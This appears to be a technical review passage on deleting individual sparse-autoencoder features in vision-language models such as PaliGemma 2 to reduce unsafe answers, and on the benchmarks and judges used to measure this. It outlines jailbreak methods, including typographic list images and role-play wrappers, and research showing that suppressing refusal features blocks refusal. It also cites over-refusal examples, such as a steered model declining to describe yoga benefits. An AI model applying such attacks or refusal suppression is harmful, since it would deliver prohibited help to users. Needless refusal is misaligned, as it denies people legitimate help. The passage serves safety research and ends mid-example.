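# Removing single safety-related features from vision-language models: effects on attack success, capability and over-refusal

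## How an image-text model works and what a learned feature is

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, so it can answer a written question about a photograph. Some papers call it a multimodal large language model, or MLLM. These models will explain or give instructions about much of what a picture shows, so some of their answers are unsafe. Developers mostly address this with further training. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have instead tried changing one small part of the model's computation. They break the model's internal states into thousands of learned components called features, pick one that seems tied to unsafe answers, and delete its contribution while the model runs. Then they check whether the answers become safer and whether the model's other behavior gets worse.

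Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They removed features one at a time from the smallest model in PaliGemma 2, a family of open vision-language models from Google DeepMind. That model is the running example here.

### From a picture and a question to an answer

The question "How do I get this off?" is harmless on its own or with a photograph of a jam jar with a stubborn label. It becomes suspicious with a photograph of a bicycle locked to a railing. To recognize this, the model has to combine the text and the image somewhere.

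*PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The image encoder, SigLIP, receives the photo at a fixed square size. At 448 pixels a side, it divides the photo into 32 rows of 32 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each of the 1,024 patches. The projector, a single linear layer, maps each vector to the width that the language model uses, which is 2,304 numbers here. The language model, Gemma 2, is an ordinary text model that processes the projected vectors, or image tokens, as if they were extra words placed before the question. It then generates the answer after the question, one token at a time, adding each token to the sequence before predicting the next.

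Inside the backbone, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the state at position $t$ after $L$ layers is just a sum,

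$$x_t^{(L)} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $x_t^{(0)}$ is the vector that entered the backbone, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m$ is what its MLP adds (a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately). What one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. The reverse also holds, which matters for anyone trying to delete something: a later layer can write the same content again.

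Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. A head at position $i$ computes weights $A_{ij}$ over the positions it may draw on, takes a weighted sum of their states, passes it through a linear map and adds the result to the stream at $i$. If $i$ is the word "this" and the heads put weight on the image tokens that cover the bicycle lock, the state at "this" will then contain information about a lock. The word starts with the same vector when the image shows the jam jar, but by the middle of the network the two states can be quite different.

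In many of these models, positions cannot attend to later ones, so question positions can draw on the image but not the reverse. *What's in the Image?* (2024) describes this for the model it examines. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) let image and question positions attend to each other and kept the restriction only for the answer. PaliGemma 2 uses the same design. In both models, the states at image positions therefore depend on what the user asked.

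How much image information reaches the question's token positions seems to depend on the task. *What's in the Image?* blocked attention from question tokens to image tokens, and the model's image descriptions failed completely. Blocking only the generated tokens from attending to the image did less damage, leaving an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.4. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on six tasks and found that predictive information specific to vision decays through the layers, while predictive information specific to language rises sharply in the late layers.

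Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that the route visual information takes to the answer in Qwen3-VL-4B depends on the question. They ran the model on pairs of images with the same question but different right answers, and copied the states at the question's tokens from one run into the other. For spatial relations ("where is the cup relative to the plate?"), the answer followed the copied text states in 98% of cases with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. For naming an object, it followed the image tokens in at least 96% of cases, which means that the last token before the answer had taken the object's identity directly from the image positions. For questions about where a single object sits in the frame, the answer followed one set of tokens on synthetic images and the other on photographs.

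Both routes end at a text position because the last token before the answer is text, so it makes sense to look for image-dependent features at text positions. Batra and colleagues trained their feature dictionaries only on the states at those positions, reasoning that these states stay close to those of the original text model while still reflecting the picture.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

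A concept such as "bicycle lock" is more plausibly a direction in the space of the state than one of its 2,304 coordinates, and looking for it among the individual numbers mostly doesn't work. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

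There also seem to be more concepts than dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored additional features in directions that were not quite independent, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. Interference stays low when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time. The paper calls it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

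A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's internal state $x$ from a few active entries of a large dictionary. The first half, the encoder, turns the state into one number per dictionary entry:

$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works as a detector for one feature, and $h_f(x)$ is that feature's activation strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the state by adding up directions:

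$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Column $f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $f$, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_f |h_f(x)|.$$

The first term grows with reconstruction error and the second with feature activity, so the solution with the lowest loss reconstructs each state from few features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

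A toy version fits in two dimensions. Let the dictionary have four entries, with decoder directions $(1,0)$ for "bicycle", $(0,1)$ for "lock", $(-1,0)$ for "jar" and $(0,-1)$ for "label". Use the same vectors as detectors, set every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ to $-0.5$, and leave $b_{\text{dec}}$ at zero. Suppose the state at the word "this" is $x = (3, 2)$ when the photo shows the bicycle. Then

$$W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}} = (2.5,\ 1.5,\ -3.5,\ -2.5), \qquad h(x) = (2.5,\ 1.5,\ 0,\ 0).$$

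Two active features now represent the state, bicycle at 2.5 and lock at 1.5, and all other features are off. The rebuilt state is $(2.5, 1.5)$, the squared error is 0.5, and the sparsity penalty is $4\lambda$. For the jar photo, the state might be $(-3, -2)$, and the active features would be jar at 2.5 and label at 1.5.

Fitting four features into two dimensions fails when a photo shows a bicycle and a jar in equal measure, because their states cancel and neither feature fires. The bias of $-0.5$ also helps here, because it keeps the lock feature off in a state such as $(3, 0.2)$, where the small "lock" component may be only interference.

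The features in the toy example have names only for convenience. A real SAE is trained without labels to reconstruct the model's internal states, and people describe its features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them most strongly.

A TopK SAE enforces sparsity by keeping the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each token and setting the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE instead learns a separate threshold for each feature and activates the feature only when its encoder output exceeds that threshold. Batra and colleagues used JumpReLU SAEs for PaliGemma 2, with one SAE for each of the backbone's 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer, and a target of 50 active features per token on average. Each layer's state of 2,304 numbers therefore becomes about 50 feature strengths, plus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The 26 layers together provide more than 400,000 features to choose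 from.

### Firing, representing and causing

Suppose one of those features is often active when the model receives unsafe requests and rarely otherwise. Calling it an "unsafe feature" can mean quite different things.

In the weakest sense, a feature is safety-related if it fires on unsafe inputs more often than on ordinary ones, measured by the share of tokens on which $h_f(x)$ is above zero. A feature can pass this test just because the unsafe questions happen to share some phrasing.

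A stronger interpretation is that the feature represents something unsafe, such as a weapon or an intention to steal. If so, it should still fire when the wording changes and weaken when the unsafe content is removed from the image. Batra and colleagues tested the first prediction by replacing the original questions with neutral ones, and kept only the features that still fired. They tested the second by changing the image while keeping the text fixed, and average activation fell for each kind of feature they studied.

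Even a feature with a sensible label can activate most strongly on the wrong part of an image. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a text model's SAEs to image tokens and checked whether the token that most strongly activated an object's feature, such as "cat", fell inside that object's box. It did only 20% of the time with one common image encoder, CLIP, but 93% of the time with another, DINOv2. The label was a fair description of something in the scene with both encoders, but it reliably described the patch only with DINOv2.

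To show that a feature causes an unsafe answer, someone has to change the feature and see whether the answer changes. Observing when it fires is not enough. Batra and colleagues found that features can fire reliably on a type of question and still have little effect on accuracy. As a control, they trained an SAE from scratch on a different model, LLaVA-MORE, and picked the ten features most strongly associated with questions about spatial relations. All ten were in one early layer and fired on every test sample. Removing them one at a time raised accuracy on those questions by 0.22 points on average, and no feature changed it by more than 1.4 points. On the same model, removing features found by their full method lowered accuracy by about 10 points each.

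A direction learned from text can causally affect what a model writes about a picture. Kravets and colleagues subtracted a concept's decoder direction from the image tokens covering an object. With the rest of the scene intact, this removed the object from the model's answer more effectively than methods that intervene in the vision encoder. However, they had trained the projector specifically to make image tokens fit the text dictionary, so the method may not work as well in an off-the-shelf model.

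Intervening on a model can give a misleading picture of how it normally works. Copying experiments by Salazar and colleagues showed the model relying on the direct route from image tokens to the last token. Yet when they blocked that route, the model switched to the route through the question's tokens and kept its accuracy. So a removal that changes nothing is fairly weak evidence that a feature plays no part. A removal that changes the answer is better evidence that the feature matters, provided that the model is otherwise intact, since a broken model would also fail to give usable burglary advice.

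### Two kinds of safety feature with opposite effects

The phrase "safety-related feature" also covers two kinds of feature whose removal has opposite effects. Removing the features that Batra and colleagues report for PaliGemma 2 makes answers safer, because the model goes along with a smaller share of unsafe requests (the attack success rate). Other features support refusal, and removing one of those should make the model less safe.

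The evidence for refusal components comes mostly from text-only models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one direction to the residual stream makes a model refuse harmless instructions. In one example, the model declines to describe the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) says that exaggerating such a direction induces refusal and removing the direction suppresses it.

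One model can contain both kinds because recognising that a request is harmful and declining to answer it are separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found them at different token positions. States at the last token of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while states at the formatting tokens that follow it cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse. Leaving those formatting tokens out of the prompt cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59%. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the harm features are upstream of the refusal features, and that suppressing the refusal features blocked refusal.

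This ordering makes the harm features hard to classify. A feature for "bicycle theft" could help trigger a refusal, in which case deleting it removes that trigger. It could also supply content for the answer, so that deleting it leaves the model unable to give specifics about cutting locks. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how much refusal training the model has had, and can't be determined from the feature's label.

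PaliGemma 2 is unusual in this respect because Steiner and colleagues started from the raw Gemma 2 checkpoint, without the later training that turns a text model into an assistant. They then trained it on captioning, reading text in images, answering questions about images, and object detection and segmentation. None of these tasks trains the model to refuse, so one would expect its harm features to contribute more to answers than to refusals. A removal that makes PaliGemma 2 safer could plausibly make a vision-language model built on a heavily safety-trained assistant less safe.

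## Measuring unsafe answers, over-refusal and general capability

To show that removing a feature made a model safer, researchers need a set of unsafe requests and a judge, usually another language model, to label the answers. They also need harmless requests to show that the model does not refuse more of them than before, and ordinary questions to show that it is still as capable. The available test sets differ a lot in what they can detect.

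### Where each benchmark puts the harmful content

Some early image-text datasets put harmful words inside the image. For *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 500 prohibited questions, 50 for each of ten topics from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, and reviewed them by hand. Their attack rewrites each question as a list heading, prints it in an image above three empty numbered items, and adds a neutral request to fill in the list. A mild example would be an image with the heading "Ways to open a sibling's locked diary" above three blank items. Across six open models, the attack succeeded for 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% when the researchers typed the questions as plain text.

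The 82.5% is the share of questions for which at least one of five attempts produced a prohibited answer. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed $1 - 0.7^5 = 83\%$ of the time. So these figures aren't directly comparable with results from experiments that sample one answer per request.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) pairs each of 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios with three images, which gives 5,040 pairs. One image is a generated picture of the question's key phrase, another shows the phrase as printed text, and the third stacks the two. The text prompt refers to the phrase only indirectly. For example, an image could show the word "fireworks" on a white card, with a prompt that asks for the steps to make the product in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 5% of the questions about illegal activity with text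 alone and to 77% with the stacked image.

The average over all 13 scenarios is harder to interpret. On legal, financial and health questions, an answer counts as safe only if it states that the model lacks the relevant certification and warns of the risk. On two political scenarios, the answer must not express any opinion. When given no image, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed these five scenarios 79% to 95% of the time. An intervention that made the model add disclaimers could therefore improve the average a lot without making the model less likely to help with crimes such as burglary.

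*JailBreakV* (2024) introduced a much larger set, JailBreakV-28K, with 28,000 cases built from 2,000 harmful requests under 16 safety policies. In 20,000 cases, the attack is a text prompt written to get around refusal training, paired with an image. In the other 8,000, the attack is in the image. A harmless version of a text case would put the locked-diary request inside a long story about a locksmith who ignores all rules, next to an unrelated photo. Most of this set therefore tests the language backbone rather than how the model handles images.

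*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,241 image-text pairs in which the danger comes from the combination of the two. The pairs cover six categories: violence, illegal activity, self-harm, erotic content, hate and privacy. Hu, Liu and colleagues started from harmful questions about risky objects and scenes, had GPT-4o rewrite each question until it looked harmless by itself, and paired it with a generated or existing image. GPT-4o and human reviewers then filtered out pairs that didn't match or weren't harmful. An item of this type pairs "How do I get this off?" with a photo of a locked bicycle. LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to only 7% of the items and GPT-4o to 21%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95%. An answer counts as unsafe if it overlooks the risk and simply responds, so some "unsafe" answers may contain little that would help anyone do harm.

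The Multimodal Situational Safety benchmark (MSSBench) adds a matching safe case. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) gives its size as 1,960 pairs, of which 1,200 are chat questions and 760 are tasks for an embodied assistant, such as a household robot. Hu and colleagues list 1,820. Each question appears with a safe picture and with an unsafe one. For example, a user might ask how to practice a golf swing, with a photo of either a driving range or a shop full of glassware. On a balanced set like this,

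$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of safe items handled correctly}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of unsafe items handled correctly}).$$

On MSSBench, a model that refuses every request scores about 50%, as does one that complies with every request. A model may also fail because it misreads the image. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) notes that models do better on the benchmark when they also receive a correct caption.

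### When the text gives the danger away

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench because in many older sets the text is enough to recognize the danger. They call this visual safety information leakage. Let $T$ be the text, $I$ the image and $J$ a safety judge. An unsafe pair leaks if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe},$$

which means that the judge reaches the same verdict without the picture. They ran Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier, on four older sets. On the FigStep questions, it labeled 54.8% of the pairs unsafe, and 54.4% unsafe both with the image and without it. The figures for the plain requests in JailBreakV-28K were 65.4% and 65.0%. With GPT-4o as the judge the gaps grew to 5.0 and 3.6 points, so the image mattered somewhat more than the first result suggests, but the text was still enough in the great majority of cases.

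How well this criticism fits FigStep depends on the prompt. Gong and colleagues designed the attack to use neutral text, but the FigStep example that Hu and colleagues show repeats the harmful words in the prompt. Hu and colleagues also describe MM-SafetyBench as having less leakage.

When a question's text reveals the harmful content of its image, a model can learn to refuse without using the image. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone, and its safety rate on the FigStep questions rose from 51% to 96%, about as high as with image-text training. On VLSBench, which avoids this leakage, the same text-only training reached 14%, while methods that used images reached 21% to 35%. Text-only training did much better in Qwen2-VL-7B, reaching 67% on VLSBench, compared with 78% for image-text training. So even without leakage, a good score doesn't prove that the model learned its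 caution from images.

Leakage also makes it harder to show that a feature is image-grounded. On a benchmark with leakage, deleting a feature that only detects words such as "steal" in the prompt might well reduce unsafe answers. Batra and colleagues used VLSBench for their safety experiment, which makes this a less likely explanation of their result.

Printed words create a related problem. The model has to read the image to answer a FigStep item, so deleting a feature that supports reading would also reduce unsafe answers. PaliGemma 2 seems to have such features. When Batra and colleagues removed five of them one at a time, accuracy on the matching part of a text-reading benchmark fell by 10 to 28 points.

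### Four ways for attack success to fall

The attack success rate over $N$ unsafe requests is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, r_i) = \text{unsafe}\,\right],$$

where $q_i$ is a request with its image, $r_i$ is the model's answer, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the judge decides that the answer went along with the request.

Every other answer counts as zero. The model may refuse, give a safe and useful answer (such as telling the user to show a locksmith proof of ownership), misunderstand the request and describe the bicycle, or produce garbled, repetitive or empty text. Only a refusal or a safe, useful answer is a safety improvement that a user would recognize.

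Misunderstanding has already made some models look safer than they are. CogVLM had by far the lowest ASR on the typed questions in FigStep, at 8.2%. Gong and colleagues read its answers and found that in most cases it had not understood the question, and it often replied that the image contained no such information. The FigStep attack raised the same model's ASR to 87%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that IDEFICS's answers counted as safe because they were about something else. They therefore added a refusal rate, the share of answers that begin by declining. No model they tested had both a low ASR and a high refusal rate.

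A model can also score as safer because it has become worse at using images. When Hu and colleagues ran 200 VLSBench items without the images, Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16% to 29.5% and its refusal rate rose from 1% to 19.5%. Some of these refusals were presumably statements that the model could not see a picture. InternVL2.5-8B's safety rate fell from 17% to 12.5%. An intervention that only made a model worse at using images could therefore look like a safety gain on one model and a safety loss on another.

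Unlearning, a kind of training that pushes a model away from harmful text, provides an extreme case. After Hu and colleagues applied one such method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model scored 99.8% for safety on the FigStep questions but zero on two general capability tests, where its output had become repetitive. Feature removal carries a similar risk. Batra and colleagues report that deleting a minority of their candidate safety features caused collapse instead of refusal.

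An invented example shows how much one number can hide. Suppose a model receives 100 unsafe requests before and after each of two interventions:

| Outcome | Before | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 80 | 56 | 56 |
| Refusal | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Safe, useful answer | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Generation collapse | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Interventions A and B both lowered the attack success rate from 80% to 56%. With A, all 24 answers that stopped being unsafe became refusals or useful answers. With B, refusals and useful answers became rarer, and the rate fell only because the model more often misunderstood the request or produced incoherent text. Among coherent, on-topic answers, 84% were unsafe both before B (80 of 95) and after it (56 of 67), so B did not make the model more careful.

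A fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 56% is a fall of 24 percentage points, or 30% of the starting value. A fall from 40% to 16% is also 24 points, but it is 60% of the starting value. Papers often describe a 24-point fall as "reduced ASR by 24%", which could also mean a relative fall, such as from 80% to about 61%. Readers need the starting value to convert between the two measures.

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes single-dimension safety metrics. It separately assesses the basic reliability of responses, actual exposure to risk, and the quality of defensive behavior in 17 models.

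### How reliable the automatic judges are

The measured fall in attack success rate (ASR) also depends on who or what judges the answers. In 2023, Gong and colleagues considered automatic judges too unstable and reviewed 66,000 answers by hand. Liu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's verdicts were as good as manual review after three engineers cross-checked them, but reported no agreement figures.

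Hu and colleagues tested safety classifiers on 200 answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B to VLSBench items. People had labeled half of the answers safe and half unsafe. Llama Guard 3, which can't process images, recognized none of the 100 unsafe answers, and the version with vision recognized 5. GPT-4o, with a prompt written for this benchmark, recognized 84 of the unsafe answers and 91 of the safe ones. So a text-only safety classifier is close to useless on requests where the danger depends on the picture, though it may work fine on the older test sets.

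GPT-4o's errors would also shrink the effect of an intervention. If $p$ is the true share of unsafe answers, a judge with these error rates reports

$$0.84\,p + 0.09\,(1 - p) = 0.09 + 0.75\,p.$$

A true fall from 80% to 56% would then appear as a fall from 69% to 51%, which is 18 points instead of 24. This assumes the judge's error rates are the same before and after the intervention, which may not hold if the intervention produces new kinds of output. The judge's prompt has only three labels (refusal, warning and unsafe), so GPT-4o has to give garbled answers a label that doesn't describe them.

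Labeling errors can partly cancel in the totals. On 200 answers from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe and human reviewers labeled 156 unsafe. On 200 answers written by GPT-4o, it labeled 163 unsafe and the reviewers labeled 154. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was only 3 percentage points lower than the reviewers' on the first set and 4.5 points higher on the second, so its bias depends on which model wrote the answers.

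A more recent comparison, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026), suggests a larger margin. It tested five models on 313 harmful prompts and found that judges disagreed by roughly 10 points of ASR. For differences of about that size, the paper relies mainly on the direction and ordering of results. Its main judge, GPT-4o-mini with a fixed rubric, decides whether the model refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The average rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, refusals score zero, and an attack counts as successful at 0.5 or above. Removing a feature could therefore lower ASR without causing any refusals, if it made answers vaguer and their average ratings fell from just above the midpoint to just below it.

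Chen and colleagues also found that image details can affect ASR as much as the choice of judge. On Gemma-3-4B, two versions of one attack image that differed in padding and borders gave ASRs 19 points apart, although the researchers sampled only one answer per prompt. This is a good reason to compare a model before and after a removal on identical items with the same judge, and to be wary of comparisons across papers.

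Judges make mistakes on harmless items as well. *Think in Safety* (2025) reports that MSSBench's automatic scoring marked some helpful answers to safe questions as wrong because they also mentioned risks. In one case, the model recommended a heavy-duty drill and told the user to put safety first. The researchers replaced the automatic scoring with three human annotators per answer, who checked the safe items for unnecessary refusals.

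### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. A good test uses harmless requests that look dangerous, because a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" may still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts of ten types, including prompts that use words with both a violent and an innocent meaning. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. For the larger *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that keep a suspicious tone. It has about 80,000 of these prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts. The larger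 size makes small changes in over-refusal easier to detect, though some of the generated prompts are probably harmful.

Researchers can run either set on a vision-language model without an image, but this won't reveal refusals that a picture triggers. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests for those with 300 harmless image-text requests. In some, an object only looks dangerous. In others, the image contains something harmful but the request opposes the harm, or the request invites a sinister reading that the picture doesn't support. Asking which costume goes with a child's toy sword would be an example of the first type. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* cautions that some items near the boundary between exaggerated and real risk remain subjective.

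The safe half of MSSBench can also measure over-refusal, provided the scoring counts refusals. Each question also appears with an unsafe image, so a model that becomes more careful only where it should will change its answer for the unsafe image and keep it for the safe one. Batra and colleagues used items from the safe half to check whether removing a feature produced new unsafe answers, but a model that had started refusing every item would have passed this check.

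### Tests of general capability

VQAv2, MMMU and MM-Vet measure different abilities. VQAv2, by Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017), asks short questions about everyday photos, such as the color of a bus. Ten people answered each question, and an answer gets full marks if at least three of them gave it. Many questions come with two similar photos that have different answers, which makes it harder to score well by guessing from the question alone.

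MMMU, by Yue, Ni and colleagues (2024), has about 11,500 questions from college-level exams and textbooks, with diagrams, charts, chemical structures and sheet music. Most are multiple choice, so they require subject knowledge and reasoning but very little writing. MM-Vet, by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), has 218 questions, which the model answers in its own words and GPT-4 grades. A single question can require reading a sign, doing arithmetic and explaining the answer.

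Batra and colleagues used yes/no questions from VQAv2 as their control for general capability. A stable score on such questions is weak evidence that open-ended answers are intact, partly because yes/no answers are so short. If removing a feature adds a 1% chance at every token that the text becomes incoherent, a one-token answer stays coherent 99% of the time, while a 100-token answer stays coherent with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Repetition, a common form of collapse, also can't appear in a one-word answer.

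Guessing hides damage as well. If a model starts at accuracy $a$ and can no longer answer a random fraction $d$ of the questions, it will still get about half of those right by chance, so accuracy falls by only

$$d\,(a - 0.5).$$

With $a = 80\%$ and $d = 10\%$, the fall is 3 points, even though the model can no longer answer one question in ten.

Safety training can make a model's written answers clearly worse while barely changing its scores on tests with one-word answers. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on pairs of better and worse answers to image-text requests. Its scores on MME, a yes/no test, fell by less than 3%, and its MMMU score went from 50.1 to 49.8. On MM-Vet, which scores written answers, it fell from 53.8 to 45.4. With a different training method, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost less than one point on MMMU and 12 points on MM-Vet. MM-Vet has 218 questions, so the standard error of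 a score is about 3 points, and a fall of 8 or 12 is unlikely to be noise. Removing one feature is a much smaller change than retraining a model's weights, so we can't assume it would cause losses of the same size.

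## How a feature is found and removed in the controlled experiments

Batra and colleagues had more than 400,000 features to choose from in PaliGemma 2, most of them presumably unrelated to unsafe answers. To narrow the list, they compared a feature dictionary for the text model Gemma 2 with one for PaliGemma 2, the vision-language model Google built from it. They call this method MMDiff, for multimodal model diffing. They reasoned that a feature whose direction changed between the two models is a better candidate for image-related behavior than one whose direction stayed the same.

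### Retraining the text model's dictionary

Batra and colleagues started with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. They trained these SAEs further on PaliGemma 2's internal states while the model processed 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2. They used the 448-pixel "mix" version of PaliGemma 2 3B, according to OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, the group's release of the finished SAEs.

This retraining does not renumber the features, so feature 500 in layer 9 should be the same unit before and after, with a somewhat different direction. Batra and colleagues checked this by searching the text dictionary for the closest match to each retrained feature, and found that none had changed number.

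Only text positions counted towards the reconstruction error. The same group had compared the alternatives in an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), on LLaVA-MORE, which has a Llama 3.1 8B backbone. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the states.

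This fraction is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average state. Averaged over layers, it was 0.005 with text positions only, 0.037 with image positions only and 0.032 with both. SAEs trained from scratch reached 0.050.

Text positions are easier because their states are closer to what the dictionary had already learned from text. A better reason to leave out image positions is that it keeps the two dictionaries comparable. Training on image positions turned many directions in the early layers towards the projector's output, which makes it much less meaningful to compare feature 500 before and after training.

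### From 416,000 features to 1,061

For each feature $f$, Batra and colleagues computed the cosine between its old and new decoder directions,

$$c_f = \cos\!\left(v_f^{\text{text}},\, v_f^{\text{VLM}}\right).$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction did not change. The researchers kept the quarter of features with the lowest cosines, which put the cut-off at 0.881, or an angle of about 28 degrees.

The cut-off is relative, so a quarter of the features would pass no matter how little the dictionary had changed. Under the paper's own matching, 96% of features count as preserved. Some of the rotation probably also comes from training noise, because two runs that differed only in random seed and data order had an average cosine similarity of 0.93.

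A direction may also rotate because the retraining changed the data as well as the model, since the SAEs went from Gemma Scope's training text to short questions about photos. Anthropic researchers introduced this kind of comparison on the Transformer Circuits Thread to find features of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only in certain situations. They retrained the SAE along two routes, one that introduced the new data first and one that introduced the changed model first, and looked for features that rotated strongly in the second step of both. MMDiff uses a single route, so it can't separate the effects of the data and the model in the same way.

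The rotated features also had to respond when the model received an image. The measure, which Batra and colleagues call visual energy, is the feature's mean squared activation on image-question inputs,

$$E_v(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{vision}}\!\left[h_f^2\right],$$

and the cut-off was 0.01. The name promises a bit too much. As Naghashyar and colleagues explain for LLaVA-MORE, they computed it at text positions, so a feature that responds only to the question can also score well. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate activation driven by the image from activation driven by the text.

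About 85,000 features passed both tests, out of a total that the paper gives as about 416,000. (Counting 16,384 features in each of 26 layers gives 425,984.) Batra and colleagues call these the adapted features. Most of them have no particular connection to safety, and the next step compares how often each one fires on two datasets. For a dataset $D$ with $n(D)$ tokens, the firing frequency is

$$p_f(D) = \frac{1}{n(D)} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_t \mathbf{1}\left[h_f(x_t) > 0\right].$$

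The baseline was ordinary VQAv2 questions, and the target for safety was the unsafe requests in VLSBench. A feature stayed on the list if its frequency on the target was at least 0.05 higher than on the baseline, and if its odds ratio was at least 3:

$$\text{OR}_f = \frac{p_f(D_{\text{target}})\,/\,\left(1 - p_f(D_{\text{target}})\right)}{p_f(D_{\text{base}})\,/\,\left(1 - p_f(D_{\text{base}})\right)}.$$

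Suppose a feature fires on 9% of the tokens in unsafe requests and 3% of the tokens in ordinary ones. The gap is 0.06 and the odds ratio is 3.2, so the feature passes. A feature that fires on 0.9% and 0.1% has a much higher odds ratio, about 9, but it fails because its gap is only 0.008.

The gap requirement means that every candidate fires on at least 5% of the target tokens, whereas the average feature in these SAEs fires on about 0.3% of tokens (50 out of 16,384). A feature that fires on a single word in a few requests, such as one specifically for bicycle locks, would probably not qualify.

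Unsafe requests also differ from VQAv2 questions in their wording, and a feature might respond only to that. Batra and colleagues therefore took the five samples that activated each feature most and replaced the question with neutral prompts such as "Describe this image." They kept the feature if its activation exceeded a fairly low threshold of 0.01 with at least one of the prompts. This test doesn't control for differences between the images. VLSBench contains generated pictures, while VQAv2 contains photographs, so a feature that responds to the look of generated pictures could pass every filter.

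For safety, 1,061 candidates remained, or about one feature in 390. The same procedure gave about 1,400 candidates for spatial reasoning and 1,070 for reading text in images.

Batra and colleagues tested how much the safety features depend on the image by keeping the text fixed and changing the image, using 300 samples for each feature that they report individually. Average activation of the safety features fell by 4.2% with another image from the same set, 8.6% with random noise and 21.8% with a plain grey image. Activation of the text-reading features fell by 36.8% with the grey image. Swapping images could be expected to have a small effect, because the replacement usually showed something unsafe too. But the safety features kept 78% of their activation with the grey image, so calling them image-grounded is only partly right.

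### Taking out the direction

Once they had a candidate, Batra and colleagues scaled its decoder direction to length 1 and removed everything in the model's internal vectors that lay along it. For a vector $y$ and a direction $v$, the operation is

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v.$$

The dot product $y \cdot v$ is the length of $y$ along $v$, and subtracting that much of $v$ leaves a vector at right angles to it. Take $y = (2, 1, 2)$ and $v = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Then

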